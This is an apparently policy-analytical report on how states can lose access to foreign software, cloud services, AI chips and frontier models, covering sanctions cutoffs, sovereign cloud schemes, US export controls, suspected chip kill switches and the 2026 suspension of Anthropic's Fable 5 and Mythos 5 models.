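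Software companies' withdrawal from Russia took more than two years. Soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft, Oracle and the German company SAP announced that they were stopping new sales there, in many cases before any law required them to. Existing customers often kept their service. In April 2023 the campaign coalition B4Ukraine was still pressing Microsoft over its continuing operations in the country (*Letter to Microsoft regarding its ongoing business activities in Russia*, 2023). In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies and the Russian government, with a transition period to 20 March 2024. Microsoft told Russian companies that they would lose dozens of cloud products around that date. An American ban on cloud services and support for the same kinds of software followed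 in September 2024.

Russian companies had no realistic recourse against these bans, but they had time to prepare. Programs installed on their own machines mostly kept working, though without official updates. In March 2022 the Russian government ordered state bodies and many state-linked companies to stop using foreign software in critical infrastructure by January 2025. The slow withdrawal helped Russia build a fallback, which weakened the penalty much as a large reserve would have.

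### Cutoffs that companies chose

Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 without being required to by sanctions. In May, Microsoft (2025) had reported no evidence that its cloud and AI products had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. On 6 August, The Guardian published new allegations about the unit's use of Microsoft's cloud, and nine days later the company announced another review. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (AP News, 2025) reports that the company disabled some of the unit's services in September after finding that its products were helping with mass surveillance of Palestinians.

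Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that every company decides what to offer its customers. The unit had about seven weeks between the article and the cutoff, and reportedly used the first days to move its data elsewhere. The rest of the Israeli military remained a customer. Many people would consider this cutoff justified, and a provider that enforced no limits on surveillance would be a poor partner for a safety agreement. But Microsoft wrote the terms, investigated the breach and decided on the penalty, and a state relying on an access guarantee would want someone else to do at least one of those things.

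AI companies have also excluded customers by location and ownership. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China and other places outside its list of supported countries that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. China had never been on the list, so the company was enforcing its existing terms, and it gave about two weeks' notice. The Chinese model suppliers Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered to help developers switch. Eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models because Microsoft went on selling them through its own cloud.

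In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to cover ownership, barring any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever that company operates. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help build rival ones. This was Anthropic's own rule, unlike the government order that stopped two of its models in June 2026. A subsidiary in Singapore could lose access because of who owned its parent, even if it had used the service as the terms required, and it had no outside body to appeal to.

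An Anthropic executive put the cost to the company at hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The prospect of losing sales therefore does not always stop a provider from cutting customers off, though it is still a deterrent when the provider expects to keep the customer. "If we started willingly cutting off our customers, we would not have a business," Milward told the MPs. Anthropic had decided that it did not want these customers, so their revenue protected them much less.

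### How much of this applies to a compliant partner

US sanctions led to the cutoffs at the ICC and in Venezuela, EU sanctions led to Nayara's, and both the US and the EU imposed sanctions on Russia. So a recipient that replaced American suppliers with European ones would still depend on a government that uses sanctions.

Most of the targets were under sanctions or lived in a country that was. None was a state that had kept a bargain to give up its own AI programme in return for access. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a compliant partner would be cut off. Milward argued that Washington has very little reason to cut off an ally that buys one of its greatest exports. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked who could be sure that a White House that now uses tariffs would not later suspend cloud services.

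The experience of the International Criminal Court gives some support to Byrne's worry. Its prosecutor lost access to email, and the court later came to depend on a licence, because of a dispute about whom it may prosecute. This happened even though the court had not broken its software contracts and its host state is an American ally. A promise of access that covered only misuse of the software would not have helped, since nobody had accused the court of misuse.

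An agreement could also address a cause of the shortest warnings. A government freezes a listed party's assets at once so that the party cannot move its money first. The same rule stops software services, although that reason does not apply to a hospital's or a court's records. When the European Union banned business software for Russia as a separate category, it allowed a transition of about three months. An access guarantee could require similar treatment for AI services, through a licence that takes effect on the day of any listing and that the provider government agrees not to revoke before a set date. The government could still break the agreement and revoke the licence, but until then the company would have clear legal permission to keep serving the customer.

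## Court pledges, stored code and sovereign clouds

A company cannot grant itself a licence of that kind, but it can promise to fight an order and arrange for someone else to continue the service. Microsoft made the best-known such offer in April 2025, a few weeks before the International Criminal Court's prosecutor was reported to have lost his email. In its European Digital Commitments, it promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure", in court if necessary. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, binding the parent company and all its subsidiaries. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres.

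Microsoft also offered something close to source-code escrow, in which an owner leaves code with a third party who must hand it over when agreed conditions are met. Microsoft said it would keep backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court required it to suspend services. Microsoft named no independent custodian in the announcement, so it is unclear who could release the code if the US government forbade Microsoft to do so.

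The court pledge is about cloud operations in Europe and probably would not help a single customer under sanctions. At a French parliamentary hearing in May 2026, a Google representative confirmed that a sanctioned judge of the International Criminal Court could not open a Gmail account, even as a private person.

### If an order came

Suppose the US government ordered Microsoft to suspend its cloud services to European governments immediately. Microsoft has promised to sue, but not to keep serving customers in the meantime. Its lawyers would ask an American court within hours to put the order on hold. Customers would notice nothing if the judge agreed, but if the judge refused or took a week to decide, Microsoft would have to obey the order or break the law. A ministry could lose its email on the first day even if Microsoft won the case a year later.

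The stored code would be used later still. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company would turn to its continuity arrangements "if we ever find ourselves losing", according to Fortune. Until then, customers would have to rely on their own backups and any other supplier they could find.

A partner that received the code would also need servers, engineers who knew the system, the customers' data and the keys to decrypt it. The servers would still belong to a company under orders not to provide the service. Google has made a similar promise to give customers its code if its service stops. At a hearing transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), its public affairs director for cloud, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, conceded under oath that customers would need their own engineers and that it would not be simple. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France,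 told the same hearing that Microsoft was still developing continuity arrangements with European partners. An unprepared partner would probably need many months to get the service running. S3NS, a French company that runs Google's cloud software, took about three years to win official approval for its service, even with Google's help throughout.

Once a partner had the service running, it would have to manage without Microsoft's security updates. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, cited an estimate from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, that attackers need five days on average to find and exploit a flaw that an update would have fixed. Other specialists had told her 24 hours. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, replied that systems without updates do not stop overnight, and that the risk would take a matter of half-years to become serious. The estimates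 are compatible, because an attacker often has to get past several defences, so one unpatched flaw may not be enough. But a government that had just lost its supplier would be an obvious target, and it would be unwise to count on having more than a few months.

### Who runs the cloud

Providers have also set up services meant to keep running without any handover. These take three main forms, and most of the information on how long each could last comes from the providers.

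| | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS and Bleu | Fully disconnected system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | A German subsidiary of Amazon | The French operator | The customer or its contractor |
| Who holds the keys | An Amazon company in Europe, or a firm the customer chooses | Not the American supplier, by its own account | The customer |
| Who supplies updates | Amazon, though European staff can work from a copy of the source code | Google or Microsoft, with the operator deciding what to install | The provider, with the customer installing them |
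| How long it could run alone | "Indefinitely", according to Amazon | 12 months for S3NS, by its owner's pledge; half-years for Bleu, on Microsoft's general estimate | No fixed limit, but the risk grows as flaws build up |

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first data centres in Brandenburg. German companies operate it, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Amazon's *AWS Unveils New Sovereign Controls and Governance Structure* says that staff who live in the EU have independent access to a copy of the source code. An advisory board of five EU citizens has a legal duty to act in the sovereign cloud's interest, though AWS counts only two members as independent of Amazon. Turner reports that the company claims the service could continue even if the United States imposed restrictions.

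That may well be true of the machines, but Amazon owns the German companies, and an American order to the parent could require it to use its control over them. Their managers might answer that German law forbids them to comply, and no court has yet had to settle such a conflict. AWS also promises customers twelve months' notice before it ends any part of the service, which is useful protection against a commercial decision but not against a government order.

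France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the SecNumCloud qualification to cloud services it considers safe for sensitive data. Geraud de Lescazes acknowledged that an American-owned company cannot get it. Google therefore supplies its technology to S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls. Google holds 5% of the shares and a non-voting observer's seat. S3NS obtained the qualification on 17 December 2025, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Google leaves each update on a quarantined server, and S3NS analyses it before deciding whether to install it, so Google cannot on its own install a change that would shut the service down.

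Bleu, which belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud and office software on similar terms. Microsoft owns no part of it. As of May 2026, Bleu had not yet obtained the SecNumCloud qualification.

An American order could stop Google or Microsoft from sending new versions to these operators, but it would not bind the people who run the data centres. A cutoff would then leave months to find a solution, much as the loss of a uranium supplier would. Geraud de Lescazes compared the arrangement to France's nuclear reactors, which began as licensed Westinghouse designs. The arrangement is somewhat weaker than that comparison suggests, because cloud software needs constant repair, while a reactor design stays usable for decades. A French operator may also be wary of serving a customer under American sanctions, as the Dutch company ProcoliX was, especially if the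 operator depends on an American licence.

The third form has no connection to the provider. With Microsoft's Azure Local, for example, the customer buys the hardware from a reseller and can run the software in its own data centre without any link to Microsoft. Google sells a similar system. Geraud de Lescazes observed that nobody can cut off a system that is already disconnected. The customer has to employ skilled staff and cannot rent extra capacity when demand rises. It should also check that the software will run without a periodic licence renewal. As with a copy of a model's weights, the provider could not stop a customer that broke its conditions.

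### Reading data and stopping a service

European debate about American cloud companies has often focused on who can read the data. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that, when senators asked, he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. ActuIA's *Sensitive Data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

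The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, wherever they store it. Using a European subsidiary may not prevent this. InfoQ's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) relays the objection that American courts can make a parent company produce data its subsidiaries hold. De Bilbao told the 2026 hearing that such demands need a judge's approval and evidence of a serious crime, and that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. Chatelain asked several times whether Microsoft would be legally obliged to hand data over once its appeals had failed, but did not get a yes or no.

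The CLOUD Act concerns access to data. The cutoffs described earlier came from sanctions, export controls and companies' own decisions, and they need different remedies. If a ministry encrypts its files and keeps the only key, Microsoft cannot read them, but it can still close the account. Code stored in Switzerland might help restore a service, but it does not keep the files private.

A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. When Russia invaded in 2022, AWS helped Ukraine move more than ten petabytes of data from 42 government authorities into its cloud. This protected the data from missiles but meant it was stored with an American company. A disconnected system in the customer's own building addresses both problems, which helps explain why defence and financial organisations buy such systems from Google.

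### The European Union's proposal

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission published a technological sovereignty package that treats interruption as a risk in its own right. Its main proposal on cloud services, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), notes that three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. The act would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. Almost every supplier would have to meet level 1, which mainly requires keeping infrastructure and customers' data in the EU.

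Protection against a cutoff starts at level 2. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would require a foreign-controlled provider to show that it has measures to prevent another country from disrupting the service. The provider would also have to show that its foreign owner cannot oblige it to apply foreign sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts them. Providers using foreign software would have to block any remote features that could disrupt it, and keep a plan for moving to other software if a foreign government imposed restrictions.

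Level 3 requires European ownership, with an exception for companies from countries the Commission has approved. An approved country must have no measures to make a provider degrade or interrupt its service. Level 4 has no exception and also rules out foreign control over how the software develops.

Microsoft's promise to sue would probably not satisfy level 2, because a lawsuit does not prevent an interruption during the case. Amazon could argue that its German structure does prevent one. S3NS seems likely to meet level 3 but might fail level 4, because Google decides how the underlying software develops. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the CLOUD Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach" for American companies, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). It is also hard to see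 how the Commission could approve the United States for level 3, given that the suspension of Anthropic's models came nine days after the package, as William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* points out.

The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, agree on a text. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expected the four levels to be one of the main points of dispute. Once the law took effect, member states would have a year to assess which level each public service needs. The Commission estimates that only about 10% of public-sector uses would need the highest levels, according to ICLE, an American think tank that opposes pushing more services towards them. ICLE argues that complete insulation is not realistically available for the cloud and AI services that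 matter most.

### From office software to frontier models

For ordinary software, there is a strong case that these measures are enough. A database or an email system works almost as well after a year without new features, and customers can switch to other suppliers. Limantour said that about two thirds of Microsoft's cloud services rest on open-source software, which outsiders can maintain. An order to cut off a whole continent also seems unlikely. De Bilbao said that using a "kill switch" would be suicidal for Microsoft after it had invested so much in Europe, though she added that the company is not the American government. Amazon's representative cited a Dutch justice ministry study from February 2026 that judged the events that could interrupt Amazon's sovereign cloud improbable. A government that uses S3NS or has its own disconnected system could reasonably expect to have time to move,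 but one that has only the court pledge could not.

Frontier AI models are harder to protect in this way. Microsoft's Swiss repository is for its code, but a partner would also need a model's weights to run it. Many of the models Microsoft offers belong to other companies, such as OpenAI, which would have to agree to leave their weights with a custodian. European engineers could use the source code to repair a storage service but not to train the next frontier model, so after twelve months cut off they would have a model at least a year old.

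The software in a sovereign cloud might already be old when a cutoff began, because new services reach these clouds late. *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the foundations of Google's AI platform were still on S3NS's 18-month list of planned additions. Geraud de Lescazes expected the AI services to arrive before the end of the year. The chips are another weakness. The Commission's annex does not cover hardware, so a cloud could meet level 4 and still depend on American processors.

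The reason for the order may matter too. A government that suspends email to put pressure on an ally has no objection to the email software itself. By contrast, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how Washington justified its June 2026 order to Anthropic partly by a security flaw in the model. A European partner that kept the model running would have defeated the purpose of that order. A judge would probably hesitate to put such an order on hold, and a company might not dare to prepare a way around it.

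A provider can still choose to supply a model that it cannot later switch off. Google says its disconnected systems already include AI. But the US government could forbid Google from delivering the next version.

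## Chip licences and suspected remote off switches

Even a cloud that no foreign company can shut down needs processors, and most of the best ones for AI come from the American company Nvidia. A state that buys its chips outright still needs things that only the supplier can provide, though it looks safer than a state that rents them because installed chips keep running after an export ban. Since 2025, buyers have also had to consider whether someone abroad could switch the machines off.

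### How quickly a stock of chips ages

A country that stops exporting chips can also withhold spare parts, repairs, software updates and every later generation. Some of the installed chips will soon break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, faults in the processors and their memory caused 220 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a processor, Meta would have lost processors at a rate of about 9% a year. At that rate, an owner without replacements would lose half its chips in just over seven years. The true rate is probably lower, because many such faults clear after a restart. The owner can also buy spares in advance.

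Software support lasts about as long. Programs use Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software, and in August 2025 a new version of CUDA dropped support for Volta chips, launched in 2017. Volta chips still work with older versions of CUDA, but developers write new models for newer versions.

A cut-off country's stock of chips falls behind other countries' much faster than it wears out. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. If a country owns 2% of the world's AI computing power when exports to it stop, and the world total keeps growing at that rate, its share after three years will be about 0.16% (2% ÷ 2.3³), even if all its chips still work.

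How much a halt in chip imports matters depends on what the chips are used for. Developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less computing, so an old chip running a new open-weight model gives better answers than the chip did when it was new. A hospital might therefore have better AI after three years without imports than it had at the start. A state that wanted to train its own frontier models, or defend itself against someone else's, would be in trouble much sooner. Even so, it would have years to find another supplier, roughly as long as uranium stocks would have given most nuclear countries in the 1970s.

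### American terms since January 2025

Chip owners depend mainly on being able to buy the next generation, so they need export rules that stay the same for years, but American rules have not stayed the same for that long.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, published the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence worldwide for advanced AI chips, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), and in effect sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, could expect a refusal. Most others, including India,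 Israel and Poland, were limited to about 50,000 advanced processors each for buyers without special approval. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. That offer came close to an access guarantee, since it promised more chips to states that accepted American security conditions.

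The offer lasted four months. Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* (2025) records that the new administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply, and promised a replacement. BIS told its officials not to enforce the old rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that it was unclear in the meantime which parts still applied. The withdrawal was good for most middle-tier countries because they escaped their quotas, but it was also a warning to any government thinking of making concessions in return for a larger quota.

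Nvidia made the H20 chip for China, weakening it to stay within the limits Washington set in 2023. On 9 April 2025 the American government told the company that the H20 needed a licence after all. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and components it could no longer use. In July it said that Washington had assured it of licences, and in August President Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. This resembles hold-up, except that the seller had the costs it could not recover. By August the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and few did.

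In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200, this time for a 25% share. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Its conditions include that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to US customers, and that exports must not divert manufacturing capacity from chips for American users. A guarantee of access on those terms would put the recipient behind American buyers in any shortage.

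China's experience is weak evidence of how the United States would treat a partner, because these controls exist to slow China down. A better test is a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which requires new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of these countries is under an American arms embargo, and Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration less than a year earlier. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these countries would pass chips on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so a Malaysian company may need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one.

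Washington had grounds for concern. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia until November, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China. A licence requirement is also much milder than a ban. But BIS issued the rule without consulting the public first, and it applies to honest buyers in the five countries as well as smugglers. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. A government that had settled its terms with the Commerce Department would therefore not have dealt with the officials who wrote the rule.

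The rule also applies to chips that buyers already own. A licence is now required for chips in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 processors. The requirement applies even if the owner imported the chips for another purpose and later rented them to a Chinese customer. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Their chips will keep running either way, but an owner that wants to buy more has to accept conditions that did not exist when it bought the first ones, which was also India's complaint about Tarapur.

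Congress may change the terms again. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Senate Banking chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Another, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where exported chips end up.

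### The accusation against Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said H20 sales would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a device. The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

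Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that any such switch would be a weakness hackers could exploit. Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason not to build one, because if it were discovered, sales would suffer in every foreign market.

Beijing had its own reason to raise doubts about the H20, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the suspicion was not absurd. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper licence, which would be a kind of off switch. His plan is also mild evidence that the chips did not already have one, or at least that he knew of none, since he would hardly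 have needed a law to add it.

### Location checks, expiring licences and remote disabling

Location reporting shows where a chip is but does not stop it. An expiring licence makes the chip or its software stop or slow down unless the owner gets it renewed. With remote disabling, the supplier sends a command that stops the chip. A supplier could combine these methods, for example by refusing to renew the licence of a chip that reported the wrong location.

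| | What exists | What remains a proposal or an allegation | Effect of disconnecting the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Optional Nvidia software, announced in December 2025 | Compulsory checks under the Chip Security Act | The reports stop |
| Expiring licence | Licences for some Nvidia software and some Intel processor features | A licence that an AI chip needs in order to run at all | The chip stops when the licence runs out |
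| Remote disabling | Reported in some chipmaking machines | China's allegation about the H20 | A command over the network cannot arrive |

Customers choose whether to install Nvidia's location software. Its software for sharing one processor among several virtual machines is closer to an expiring licence, because it slows down if it cannot obtain a valid licence. Intel has sold server processors with some functions that stay off until the customer pays for them, which shows that licensing part of a chip's hardware is practical. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely shut down its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The report shows that suppliers of critical equipment sometimes keep this power, but it is not evidence that the chips themselves can be disabled remotely.

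The March 2026 committee text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require less than Foster had described. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that could reveal whether someone had diverted an exported chip. The mechanism could be hardware, software or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that audits catch little if the owner knows when they are coming.

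The strictest option is a ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip was not in Beijing, but not whether it was in Malaysia or Singapore. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away but never nearer.

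The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If he is right, location checks could help honest buyers. Washington put all five countries under a licence requirement partly because it cannot tell which buyers resell their chips. A Malaysian company that could prove its chips had not been moved would have a good case for an exemption. But it would also be regularly giving a foreign government information about its computers, and it might worry that a later law would penalise a failed check.

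### Why a buyer cannot rule out an off switch

No ordinary test can prove to a buyer that a chip has no remote off switch. Suppose the chip shuts down on receiving one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, and a laboratory testing a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

Disconnecting the chips from outside networks is a better defence against a remote command, but it would cause an expiring licence to lapse, because no renewal would arrive. The buyer can check for short licences by running a few chips in isolation for a year or two. A disconnected data centre is also of little use for services that the public reaches over the internet.

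The supplier could add a switch after the sale through an update to the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware with Nvidia's digital signature. This keeps out attackers, but the owner must either trust each update or live with the flaws it would fix. Even if Nvidia is honest, someone else might tamper with the hardware on its way to the customer. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe American intelligence officers intercepting network equipment in transit and installing surveillance devices before sending it on.

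Physical inspection can reveal some changes to a chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues (2023) took chips apart, photographed their circuits with an electron microscope and compared the images with design files that they had altered in 40 places. They found 37 of the alterations. All three misses were in the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of those tested. The H20's features are several generations smaller, and it has tens of billions of transistors. The method destroys the chip it examines, so a buyer would have to test random samples and assume that the rest were the same. It also requires the original design, which Nvidia does not publish, and it would not expose a switch that the designer had included deliberately, because the chip would match its design.

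An open design would let outside engineers look for such a switch in the plans, and inspecting the chips under a microscope could then show whether the factory had followed them. The supplier would also have to publish the firmware's source code, so that the buyer could compile it and check the result against the firmware on the chip. Nvidia has published part of its driver code since 2022, but the firmware on its chips remains closed. Under a less demanding arrangement, the supplier would show its designs only to inspectors whom both governments trust.

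The buyer could also ask for chips that accept an update only if both buyer and supplier have signed it. Some proposals would extend this shared control to several states. The supplier could then no longer add an off switch without the buyer's agreement. But the supplier would also lose the power to push through urgent security fixes on its own, and Washington would have to license the export of chips that it could not later change.

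## The eighteen-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its servers without a hidden off switch, by no longer answering requests. On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to cut off every customer in the world from its two newest models, which it had launched three days earlier.

### From launch to return

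Since April, Anthropic had kept its Mythos models from the public because they are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Selected companies and agencies could use them through Project Glasswing to repair their own systems. RUSI recounts that on 2 June Anthropic announced it would widen this access, partly to make amends with European organisations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the company offered Mythos to the European Union after weeks of negotiation. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* names the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as the body that would use it. Also on 2 June, an executive order invited developers to show new models to the US government before release.

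On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

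How long Anthropic had to comply is in dispute. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) states that the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. In its published statements, Anthropic says only that the order took effect immediately. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, presents the 90-minute figure as Anthropic's side of an argument with the White House.

On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all American. The letter also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A French engineer at one of these companies could therefore use the model before any French government agency.

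Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still talking to the government on 30 June about access for Glasswing's international partners. A note dated 1 July says that access to both models "is now restored", but doesn't specify whether those partners were included. A day later, Chatham House could only presume that the EU would get Mythos back.

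Published accounts disagree on some of these dates. Chatham House puts the shutdown a day after the order, while Fortune (2026) reported it as late on Friday. Time zones may explain the difference, since 5:21 pm in Washington was 10:21 pm in London. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) places the second letter one week after the first, though the dates it gives are two weeks apart. The German Marshall Fund dates the partial return of Mythos to 30 June, four days after it happened. The controls lasted 18 days, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* counts 19, which is about how long Fable's public users waited.

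### A private letter and a new kind of export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports that could harm national security. Its export bureau, BIS, usually does this through published rules. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that a certain export now needs a licence, which takes effect without public notice or comment. BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter in this case applied to all foreigners.

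Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Its legal grounds were a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter required a licence regardless of country or use, so even a Canadian lawyer needed one. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the fear about military intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for applying the regulation so broadly.

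It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer abroad sends Fable a question, an answer crosses the border but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. American law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", but a Fable user never sees the weights or the code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked it.

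Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce might defend its reading by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this, so Commerce could argue that access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay doubts that this would succeed, because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available.

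Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and some of a model's answers could fit that definition, such as instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify controlling the dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block them.

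Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, while the case was pending. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, probably sooner than it would have by suing. A promise like Microsoft's to contest such orders in court might not have shortened the interruption.

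In July the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. For these letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but in this case an ally could not count on its friends at the State Department. Kessler also said that developers who avoided the new voluntary reviews now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

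### The security argument

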